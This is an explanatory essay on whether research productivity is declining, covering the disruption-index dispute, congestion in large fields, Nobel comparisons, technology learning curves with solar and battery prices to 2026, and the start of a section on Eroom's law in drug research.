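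Only 0.84% of papers open a gap. Their odds of reaching the most-cited 1% in their field and year are 57% higher than those of papers that link no new concepts. Papers that link new concepts without opening a gap have no such advantage in the main data, though they do in several other databases. Gap-opening papers get 6% fewer citations than the comparison group in their first five years, but they overtake it after about eight years and have 31% more over 20 years. They tend to come from small teams of early-career researchers.

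The citation advantage appears in all six databases that Kedrick and colleagues examined, so it probably doesn't come from one way of labelling concepts. It is still a correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure of progress. For work that won Nobel Prizes, the estimate is positive but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The share of papers that open gaps rose until about 1930 and has fallen steadily since, a trend that offers less support for the renewal view. However, the same rise and fall appears when Kedrick and colleagues shuffle the concept labels at random, which suggests that much of it comes from the growth of the network. As more concepts become connected, fewer new links can open a gap. The number of papers that open gaps may also have grown even as their share fell, since scientists now publish far more papers.

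### AI and the range of topics

AI improves research methods, which could either open new questions or draw scientists towards old ones. Castellacci and colleagues cite figures that suggest the second: scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrinks by 4.63%. The figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025.

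To measure the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread. AI-assisted papers spread 4.63% less than other papers, at the median, and they spread less in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues compared AI-assisted papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a cluster of papers to a literature doesn't narrow the range of topics the rest covers. The range of science as a whole would shrink only if scientists left other topics to join the cluster, which this comparison can't show. The difference in output also depends partly on which scientists adopt AI, although it remained when the study compared scientists with similar early careers.

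Most of the evidence concerns older forms of machine learning. Hao and colleagues call their findings on the latest generative AI preliminary, and they leave out mathematics and computer science.

The most likely reason for the clustering is the availability of data. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. *The Thrill of Surprise*, from the University of Chicago group of James Evans, a co-author of the study, argues that breakthroughs will need AI that extends what scientists can observe and test as well as how they reason. A model trained on existing measurements can speed up work on the questions those measurements cover, but for most other questions someone has to collect new data, and may first have to build the instrument.

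## What citation, prize and discovery records show

Counts of scientific papers do not show a fall in research productivity. In *Growth of global science*, Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026) compared journal output with university research staff and spending in 47 countries, which publish more than 90% of the world's papers. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, although growth levelled off after 2015. Papers per unit of spending have stayed roughly flat since 2003.

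Paper counts are a poor guide to progress, so researchers have looked for better evidence in citations, Nobel Prizes and catalogues of individual discoveries, such as asteroids.

### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, is a score for how far a paper breaks with earlier work. It assumes that when a paper makes older research obsolete, later authors cite the paper and stop citing the work it built on. The formula is:

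disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1.

For example, a paper's score might be based on five later papers. Three cite it but none of its references, one cites both it and one of its references, and one cites only a reference. The score is (3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4. If the first three had also cited a reference, the score would be (0 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.8.

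Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated this score for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010, using citations from the first five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Important discoveries can also have low scores. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 method for calculating the structure of electrons, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22 because it extended a theorem that physicists kept citing.

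The average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For patents, the fall between 1980 and 2010 ranged from 79% in computers and communications to 92% in drugs and medicine. Most of the decline came early, and the patent scores began to stabilise between 2000 and 2005.

Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, cites an estimate that scientific publishing has grown by about 5% a year since 1945. At that rate, about 24 times as many papers would be published in 2010 as in 1945, so if the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant, their share would fall to about 1/24 of its 1945 level. This resembles Kortum's model, in which growing research effort produces a steady flow of records.

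The 2023 study nevertheless argues against depletion as the cause. The scores fell in a similar way across all fields, and fields would be unlikely to use up their easy problems at the same time and rate. This is a reasonable objection to a simple version of the depletion argument, but a change in record-keeping or citation habits would also produce a similar fall everywhere.

### Missing reference lists

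In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that record-keeping caused the decline. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, no later paper can count towards B or R. In the five-paper example, F would become four and the others zero, so the score would rise from 0.4 to 1. If databases are missing more lists for older papers, average scores will start too high and fall as the records improve.

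About 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original data scored exactly 1. A fault in the plotting software left them out of the score distribution charts, but they remained in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

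The sample of 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, whereas the main results of the 2023 study used the commercial Web of Science. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) found 48 of the 100 papers in Web of Science, which had proper reference lists for 45. Their original study had excluded the other three. They also matched most of the critics' SciSciNet sample to a third database and found that 20% of the matched works were not research. These works included editorials, obituaries, book reviews and the Captain Underpants children's books.

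This is a good answer to the claim that 93% of the suspicious papers were errors, but it doesn't explain why removing the papers that score 1 from the Web of Science data had such a large effect. Some of those papers may really have had no references, as with Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography, and removing them would then discard the work the index is meant to detect. But the averages depend heavily on them. They make up 4.3% of the papers and so contribute 0.043 to an average score of 0.040, which means the other papers average slightly below zero.

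The two sides use the same statistical model but disagree about what it shows. Holst and colleagues added an adjustment for papers without references, and concluded from the resulting curves that the decline for papers had disappeared. Park and colleagues ran the same model on their own data and found that the score still fell by a statistically significant 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. With more than 22 million papers, however, even a tiny change would be significant, so the size of the fall matters more. A fall of 0.082 is between a sixth and a quarter of the unadjusted falls in the social and physical sciences. The model also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists, so missing data may not explain all of the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted falls.

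Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which is 0.09. But on an index that runs from −1 to 1, a gap that small mostly suggests that the index is poor at identifying Nobel-winning work.

### Longer reference lists and other problems

Reference lists have also grown longer, which lowers the score even when every list is complete. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a standard work on methods. One of the three later papers that cited the example paper but none of its sources also cites the methods work, and so do five other papers that don't cite the example paper. F falls to two, B rises to two and R rises to six, so the score drops from 0.4 to zero, though the paper's contribution is the same.

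*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) measured this effect in 47 million papers. The average disruption score falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, then stays near zero. The study was about team size and doesn't settle whether disruption has declined over time, but it also tested whether the index recognises important work. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper 73% of the time. For the journal Science's Breakthroughs of the Year, the figure is 26%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

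Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raised the same concern about the trend. They examined 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and argued that any change left after adjustment was no larger than noise. The original team replied that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline, and that the study left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations.

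Nature published a revised version of the Holst critique on 12 August 2026, with a reply. The preprint's title called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the published title says only that they "can partially drive" it. The critics' university, VUB, still says almost all of the decline disappears, but adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, where Michael Park now works, says the decline remains large under the critics' own model. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the two teams also disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science analysis properly.

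The three original researchers increasingly rely on other people's results. They co-wrote *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review that lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of these use citation data, so they can share the same faults. The studies that don't use citations are more persuasive, but most of them cover patents, products or art instead of science. One, based on the wording of US patents, finds that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The review also records exceptions, including rising disruption in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research.

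Even an accurately recorded decline in the disruption index might not mean that the quality of ideas has fallen. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) used another study's data to rank countries on the index and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top. More than half of these two countries' articles from 2010 had positive scores, compared with 27% of China's. One possible explanation is that researchers in smaller systems cite local work in place of the usual international references. Another is that a few citations are enough to produce a positive score. For example, a paper scores 0.33 if only three later papers are counted, two that cite it but none of its references and one that cites both it and one of its references.

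Some decline in the index is probably real, since it remains after the critics' adjustment, but it is much smaller than the headline figures suggested. The decline is also weak evidence about research productivity, because the index does not measure effort and cannot distinguish a change in what authors cite from a change in what they discover.

### Crowded fields

Citation records can also show whether new work displaces old work. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, it measured how unequally citations were distributed and how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed.

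In years when researchers in a subject published more papers, the subject's most-cited papers received a larger share of citations and kept their places in the ranking. New papers were less likely to become highly cited or to disrupt existing work. The few that did become highly cited rarely gained their citations gradually.

Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Suppose that every researcher in a field writes one paper a year and reads 100. In a field of 1,000 researchers, each new paper has an average of 100 readers, or 10% of the field. In a field of 100,000, it still averages 100 readers, or 0.1%. An idea that needs a tenth of the field to take it seriously could spread in the smaller field but would stall in the larger one. Authors and reviewers who have read different new papers still know the same famous ones, so they keep citing those.

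In this example, the larger field could have a hundred times as many good ideas left, and it would still be hard for any one of them to get attention. Chu and Evans therefore describe a congestion effect, which can slow progress without any depletion. In the idea production function, congestion lowers λ, the gain from having more people work at the same time, whereas depletion raises β.

Crowding and depletion also call for different remedies. If a crowded field split into ten communities with their own journals and conferences, new ideas would spread more easily within each one, but the remaining problems would be as hard as before. Hiring more researchers could help a depleted field but might make a crowded one worse.

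Congestion may also account for part of the fall in the disruption index. If authors in large fields always cite the famous papers, more of the papers that cite a new paper will also cite its references, which lowers its score.

The evidence for congestion is less secure than the mechanism, because fields get older as they grow. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that the passage of time could explain both trends. A new field may try several approaches before settling on a productive one, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, the leading papers might keep their places because they are right and nobody has found anything better, which is closer to depletion. Separating congestion from depletion would require evidence from fields that grew or shrank suddenly for outside reasons.

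### Comparing Nobel Prizes

Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen judged the importance of discoveries by surveying scientists rather than by using citations. For their 2018 article in The Atlantic, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own subject and say which was more important. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs.

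The physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, and they rated every decade from the 1940s to the 1980s below the lowest-rated of those three decades. In chemistry and in medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century did slightly better than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that important breakthroughs were arriving at a roughly constant rate even though the world was spending far more on science, so each one took much more effort.

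Hindsight could bias the comparison towards older work. Quantum mechanics has had a century to prove useful, and every physicist learns it as a student. A discovery from the 1980s has had less time to change other fields, and a physicist in a different specialism may barely know it. This bias would make progress seem to have slowed even if it hadn't. But it doesn't explain the results for chemistry and medicine as easily, because the later discoveries there did as well as the earlier ones or better.

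Prizes also come long after the work. The survey stopped at the 1980s because the Nobel committees had honoured too few discoveries from later decades to allow a fair comparison. Collison and Nielsen treat this shortage as a further sign of decline, and Park and colleagues say the growing gap between discovery and prize suggests that recent work is not as good as earlier work.

A growing gap between discovery and prize could equally mean that science is producing more prizeworthy work than the Nobel committees can reward. The committee for each subject awards one prize a year. If 1.5 deserving discoveries appear each year and the committee honours them in order, the queue grows by one every two years. After 40 years it contains 20 discoveries, and a new one waits 20 years.

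Because the number of prizes is fixed, prize records also don't measure how much good work there is. If the number of excellent discoveries in a subject doubled, the committee could still honour only one a year, and most of the extra ones would go unrecorded. The winners should improve somewhat, because the committee would have more to choose from, but perhaps not by much. In the earlier search example, ten times as many attempts only about doubled the best result, even with a power-law tail. The total output of good science could therefore have risen a lot while the winners' ratings stayed level, though the level ratings do suggest that the best discoveries have not improved in line with the effort behind them.

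### Asteroids, mammals and elements

Arbesman's study of asteroids, mammal species and chemical elements avoids most of these problems because it counts the discoveries themselves, so nobody has to judge their importance and missing references have no effect. The size or weight of each discovery also gives an independent measure of how hard it was to find.

At the rate Arbesman measured, the average diameter of newly discovered asteroids shrank by a factor of more than 150 between 1802 and 2008. An asteroid's brightness depends on the area that reflects sunlight, so one with a diameter 150 times smaller is more than 20,000 times fainter at the same distance. An astronomer in 1802, working by eye with a small telescope, could not have seen it.

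Better tools more than made up for this. Astronomers had found just over 300 asteroids in the 90 years before 1891, when Max Wolf, an astronomer in Heidelberg, began to find them by photography. A long exposure shows objects too faint for the eye to see, and an asteroid leaves a short streak as it moves against the stars. Larger mirrors, electronic detectors and software that compares images followed, and the Rubin Observatory's first batch of discoveries in 2026 had more than 30 times as many asteroids as astronomers found in those 90 years.

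Newly discovered asteroids are getting smaller partly because astronomers have already found the large ones and partly because new telescopes reveal small ones that were previously out of reach, so their size doesn't measure depletion alone. Small asteroids far outnumber large ones, so each improvement in sensitivity puts a larger supply within reach. To isolate depletion, astronomers would have to follow a single size class, such as asteroids more than 100 kilometres across. Discoveries in that class must eventually stop, however good the telescopes become.

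Chemical elements have no such growing supply of candidates, because each step up the periodic table adds only one. Better tools, from batteries to reactors and accelerators, kept discoveries coming at a steady long-run pace and delayed the slowdown until the past decade.

Mammals are the least informative of the three because body size has become a worse guide to how hard a species is to discover. Biologists now sometimes recognise a new species by comparing the DNA of animals that museums have held for decades, and a large animal may be no easier to identify this way than a small one.

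These catalogues don't record research effort, so they can't show whether research productivity fell. They show that the objects easiest to find get used up, and that the effect on the pace of discovery depends on how many harder ones a better instrument makes it possible to find.

The table compares each measure with the three positions: that ideas are getting harder to find, that the measured decline has other causes, and that new tools and fields renew the supply of problems.

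| Measure | What it captures | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per researcher | Volume of publication | None, because papers vary so much in value |
| Disruption index | Whether later authors cite a work without its references | Harder to find, but only weakly after corrections |
| Turnover among the most-cited papers | How easily new work gains a field's attention | Other causes, chiefly congestion |
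| Comparisons of Nobel-winning discoveries | How important scientists judge the best work of each decade | Harder to find, most clearly in physics |
| Size and number of new asteroids | Difficulty and pace of discovery | Renewal through better instruments |
| Weight and number of new elements | Difficulty and pace of discovery | Harder to find, especially in the past decade |
| Size and number of new mammal species | Difficulty and pace of discovery, roughly | None clearly |

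## What technology learning curves show

Cost records for manufactured products are a better guide to effort than catalogues of discoveries, because many industries also record how much they have made, and output is a rough stand-in for the effort spent on improving a product. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright used such figures to show how aircraft get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. The relationship he proposed, now known as Wright's law or the *learning curve*, is:

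cost of a unit = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, this factor is 0.80, so the cost falls by about 20%. The percentage fall per doubling is the *learning rate*. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 20% as a typical figure, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th.

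A constant learning rate means diminishing returns, because each further 20% fall in cost requires the industry to produce as much as it has in its whole history. The table shows how the cost falls for a product that costs $100 when its makers have produced 1,000 units.

| Cumulative output | Cost per unit | Extra output since the previous row | Fall in cost per 1,000 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
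| 1,000 | $100 | – | – |
| 2,000 | $80 | 1,000 | $20 |
| 4,000 | $64 | 2,000 | $8 |
| 8,000 | $51 | 4,000 | $3.20 |
| 16,000 | $41 | 8,000 | $1.28 |

Wright's law is a version of the idea production function. If A is the amount of product that a dollar buys, and annual output takes the place of research effort, then λ is 1 and β is 1/b. A 20% learning rate gives a β of about 3.1, and a 50% learning rate gives a β of 1. The value of 3.1 is not comparable with the similar estimate for the US economy, because a factory's output is not the same as its research.

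### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law against alternative laws using cost and output records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. For each test, the researchers picked a past year, fit each law to the data up to that year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

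| Law | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright with a delay | Cumulative output one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | The date | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual output | Worse in the short term |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual output | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative output and the date | Fitted past data well but forecast badly |

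Moore's law here means that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced. Nagy and colleagues left the Nordhaus law out of their final comparison because its forecasting errors were large and erratic. The other five laws performed similarly. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of law.

The test also helped Wright's law by supplying the output figures for later years, which a forecaster would have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. When one predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

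### Why output and time are hard to tell apart

The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws might perform so similarly. If output grows exponentially, they give the same forecasts.

Suppose an industry's cumulative output doubles every three years and its costs fall by 20% per doubling. Costs then fall by about 7% a year, and the record fits both Wright's law and Moore's law perfectly. Their predictions differ only if growth in output changes. If cumulative output starts doubling every six years instead, Wright's law predicts that the cost after 12 years will be 64% of its current level, while Moore's law predicts 41%.

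Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially in nearly all 62 cases, so their data gave few chances to tell the laws apart. The difference matters to governments because buying more of a technology can make it cheaper if Wright's law describes cause and effect, whereas waiting could save money if costs fall with time for other reasons.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Falling costs would then raise output, and the two would be correlated even if nobody learned anything from making more of the product.

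### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a trend with random shocks, each of which permanently shifts the cost. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the typical squared error is proportional to

h + h² ÷ m

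where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it dominates when the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back. With five years of changes, the typical error is about three times as large 20 years ahead as five years ahead. Using 16 years of changes cuts the 20-year error by about a third.

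The forecast errors in the data grew with time much as this formula predicts, though they were larger than the simplest model allows. Farmer and Lafond got a better match by assuming that a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. They also found that the technologies that improve fastest are the least predictable.

If depletion worsened over a technology's life, costs should fall more slowly than past trends imply. Farmer and Lafond found a slight tendency of this kind, but it was statistically significant only for forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where they had fewer technologies to test. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

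### Solar panels and batteries up to 2026

Solar power has one of the longest and steepest records of falling prices. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980, the price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond expected this to continue but estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

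Their formula's central forecast for 2026 is about 22 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. In November 2026 the benchmark price of modules leaving China was 10.6 cents, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). That is less than half the forecast even before adjusting for inflation, though many buyers also pay for shipping and tariffs. The price is well within the forecast's 95% range, but this is a weak test of the formula because the range runs from about four cents to $1.25.

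The cost of building a whole solar plant has also fallen. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) report in the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* that the global average was $667 per kilowatt in 2025, down 88% since 2010. They estimate a worldwide learning rate of 34%, meaning that the cost falls 34% each time total capacity doubles. Total solar capacity reached 2,392 gigawatts in 2025, including 511 gigawatts added that year. If the world keeps adding 511 gigawatts a year, the next 34% fall will take nearly five years and the one after that more than nine. Dardour and colleagues expect the cost to fall by 39% by 2030 but by only another 14% from 2030 to 2035.

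The learning rate also depends on whose output is counted. Dardour and colleagues estimate solar learning rates ranging from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe, but European engineers are unlikely to have learned three times as fast as Brazilian ones. China has more than 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity, so both regions benefited from production that their own totals leave out. Brazil probably started from a much smaller base, which would spread a similar fall in panel prices over more doublings.

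Recent changes in solar module prices have had little to do with research. Prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to a rapid expansion of Chinese factories that forced manufacturers to sell at close to cost. Even with a 34% learning rate, a fall of that size would require a sixfold rise in cumulative output, but total capacity grew by only 27% in 2025, a record year for new solar plants.

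Silver, which carries the current in solar cells, has pushed costs up. Its price rose by more than 180% in a year and it now makes up 16–17% of the cost of a module, according to pv magazine's *Solar module prices lagging behind soaring silver costs* (2026). If nothing else had changed, this rise would have made modules about 12% more expensive to produce. At a 20% learning rate, that would cancel the savings from half a doubling of cumulative production. Several manufacturers have launched or plan to launch cells that use less silver, so an expensive input can also lead to better methods.

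Batteries have a similar record. Packs cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of 93%, according to Colin McKerracher of the research company BloombergNEF. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributed the latest drop to surplus factories, intense competition and a switch to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper battery chemistry. Of these, only the switch in chemistry improved the battery's design.

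Battery prices rose to $117 in 2026, although BloombergNEF had expected them to fall again. This was only the second annual increase since its records began in 2010 (Kothari, 2026, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). The increase was 5% after inflation (TGRT Haber, 2026, *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi*). Demand for grid-storage batteries was unexpectedly high, and tariffs and a shift to local production helped raise North American prices by 16%. Prices fell by 4% in Europe, where buyers had better access to cheap Chinese batteries.

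Wright's law cannot predict a price rise, because cumulative output never falls. Battery packs for grid storage became 45% cheaper in 2025 and then 23% more expensive in 2026, and changes in engineering knowledge are unlikely to explain both swings. However, one year of rising prices does not end a 15-year decline. iDNES.cz's *Baterie ve světě zdražily o pět procent* gives a forecast of $112 for 2027.

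### Why costs follow a power law

In 1986 the economist John Muth explained Wright's law with a search model like Kortum's, except that a new method has to be cheaper than the best so far. Suppose each attempt produces a method that is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $1, and the best method so far costs ten cents. The next attempt has a one in ten chance of finding a cheaper method, which would cost five cents on average. Once the best method costs five cents, the chance of improving on it is one in 20. Each success halves the cost on average, but the next success takes twice as long to find.

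McNerney and colleagues show that the expected cost in this case is exactly 1 ÷ (1 + number of attempts) dollars, or ten cents after nine attempts and one cent after 99. In the long run, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost, so b is 1 and the learning rate is 50%.

The bounded search from the earlier table produces a learning curve when its results are expressed as cost. The best of 100 draws in that table scored about 0.99 out of 1. If the score is the share of the original cost that engineers have removed, about 1% of the cost remains after 100 draws and 0.1% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in draws therefore makes the product ten times cheaper, even though the score barely changes. This can continue only if costs can get arbitrarily close to zero. If a solar cell always needs some silver, for example, the curve must eventually flatten.

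A 50% learning rate is much faster than most industries achieve. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is because the parts of a product depend on one another. A lighter engine, for example, may need new mountings and a different gearbox. In their model, engineers pick a component at random and change it, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. They keep the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls. The result is

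b = 1 ÷ (γ × d)

where d is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the engineers picked, and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The table uses γ = 1, as in the example above.

| Components affected by each change | b | Learning rate | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
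| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 10 | 0.10 | 7% | about 1,000-fold |

To see where the difference comes from, suppose every component costs ten cents and a new version of each is equally likely to cost any amount up to $1. A change that affects only one component has a one in ten chance of saving money. If a change affects three, their new costs must add up to less than 30 cents, which has about a one in 220 chance. Once every component costs five cents, the chances fall to one in 20 and about one in 1,800. Halving the cost therefore makes success half as likely when a change affects one component and an eighth as likely when it affects three.

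The number of components does not affect a product's long-run learning rate, though a product with more components takes longer to reach it. A few highly connected components can hold back all the others. As the rest get cheaper, these bottlenecks make up a growing share of the total cost, and the product improves in occasional jumps instead of steadily. Solar installations show a similar imbalance, because their modules have become cheaper faster than their other parts.

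In this model, a product's design determines how quickly research gets harder. Engineers could therefore speed up progress by dividing a product into parts that they can improve separately, a method gain that would change the slope of the curve as well as the current cost. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launches, finds a possible example. The cost of putting a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but it has fallen faster per doubling since about 2010, a period that includes the first reusable orbital boosters. The change in slope doesn't show whether the parts within the designs also became less interdependent.

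McNerney and colleagues propose testing their model by mapping which components of real products affect one another, then comparing the result with each product's learning rate. But γ also affects the learning rate, and nobody has a good independent way to measure it. The model also assumes blind trial and error, whereas engineers use scientific knowledge and learn from past failures. It can explain why a smooth power law might appear, but observing one does not confirm the model, because Muth's simpler model produces the same shape.

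### Research, scale and practice

A learning curve combines the effects of everything that makes a product cheaper. Research is one cause, but larger factories also spread fixed costs over more units, suppliers may charge less, and workers get faster with practice. Data on cumulative output don't separate these causes or show how much research each improvement took. A curve can stay regular even when research productivity falls greatly, as happened with computer chips.

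In the test of the 62 technologies, Goddard's law, which uses only annual output and so describes pure economies of scale, forecast costs only somewhat worse than Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues conclude that scale accounts for much of the predictability but that learning also contributes, since cumulative output improved the short-term forecasts.

Shrinking industries would provide a better test of whether scale or knowledge is the main cause of falling costs. When annual output falls, costs should rise again if the main cause is scale, but stay down if it is knowledge. Nagy and colleagues had hardly any such cases, because output in their database rarely fell by much. To separate the effects of research from those of practice, economists could look at new factories that use the latest design but have inexperienced workers. The first units these factories make should already be cheap if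 the savings come from research, and expensive if they come from practice.

The technologies in these databases are also mostly successes. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and output. A product that didn't get cheaper might not have stayed on the market that long, and few people would have compiled its prices.

Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and US corn, because these showed no statistically significant improvement. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error ranges therefore apply to technologies already known to improve, and are too optimistic for a new one that might not.

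### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Nuclear and solar power became practical at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a satellite first used solar cells in 1958. The price of solar modules then fell by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants doubled or tripled, according to Farmer and Lafond. For decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

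McNerney and colleagues' model can explain slow progress in a plant whose systems depend heavily on one another, but not a rise in cost, because the engineers in the model reject every change that raises cost. Real engineers may have to accept such changes to meet safety rules. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has affected the cost of both nuclear and coal power. A plant with more safety systems is partly a different product, so its higher cost per kilowatt-hour doesn't show that engineers became less productive or ran out of ideas.

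Hydropower has also become 41% more expensive since 2010, and geothermal electricity 53%, according to Dardour and colleagues. Costs would rise like this if developers built on the best sites first, but that would reflect a shortage of good sites rather than of good ideas. Hydropower's most recent increase had other causes: its electricity became 9% more expensive in 2025 because of less favourable water conditions and higher financing costs, even though plants became 10% cheaper to build.

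After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes such commodities from technologies like Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well. If miners took the most accessible coal first, better machinery must have roughly offset the difficulty of mining the seams that remained. Prices alone can't show how large either effect was.

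## Drug discovery: better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug research is the hardest case for the view that better methods make up for the loss of easy problems. Between 1950 and 2010, its tools improved enormously, but the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and three colleagues, named this trend *Eroom's law*, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

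Scannell reports a hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar over 60 years, equivalent to a halving every nine years, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD. Approvals stayed at about 20–30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug kept rising. Wage-adjusted figures from Bloom and colleagues show a slightly slower decline, with a halving about every 11 years between 1970 and 2007.

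*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the improvements in tools. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Finding a protein's structure with X-rays came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold in under two decades.

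Drug research looks more productive on some other measures of output. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes a study by the economist Hult that measured drugs by their effect on health and found that productivity rose by about 30% from 1980 to 2009, while Eroom's law implies a ninefold fall. Part of the difference may come from new doses, formulations and uses of existing drugs, which can help patients a great deal but don't count as new drugs. Health gains are hard to measure, though, because doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a drug. Even a 30% rise is less than 1% a year, which is very little for an industry whose tools improved so much.

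### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. Scannell still thinks they are broadly right for the period up to 2010, according to Pablo Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*.

New drugs have to compete with old ones, which is known as the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would be hard to sell if every listener already owned the Beatles' records and never tired of them. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to about 10% of what it was, and the drug works as well as before. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.

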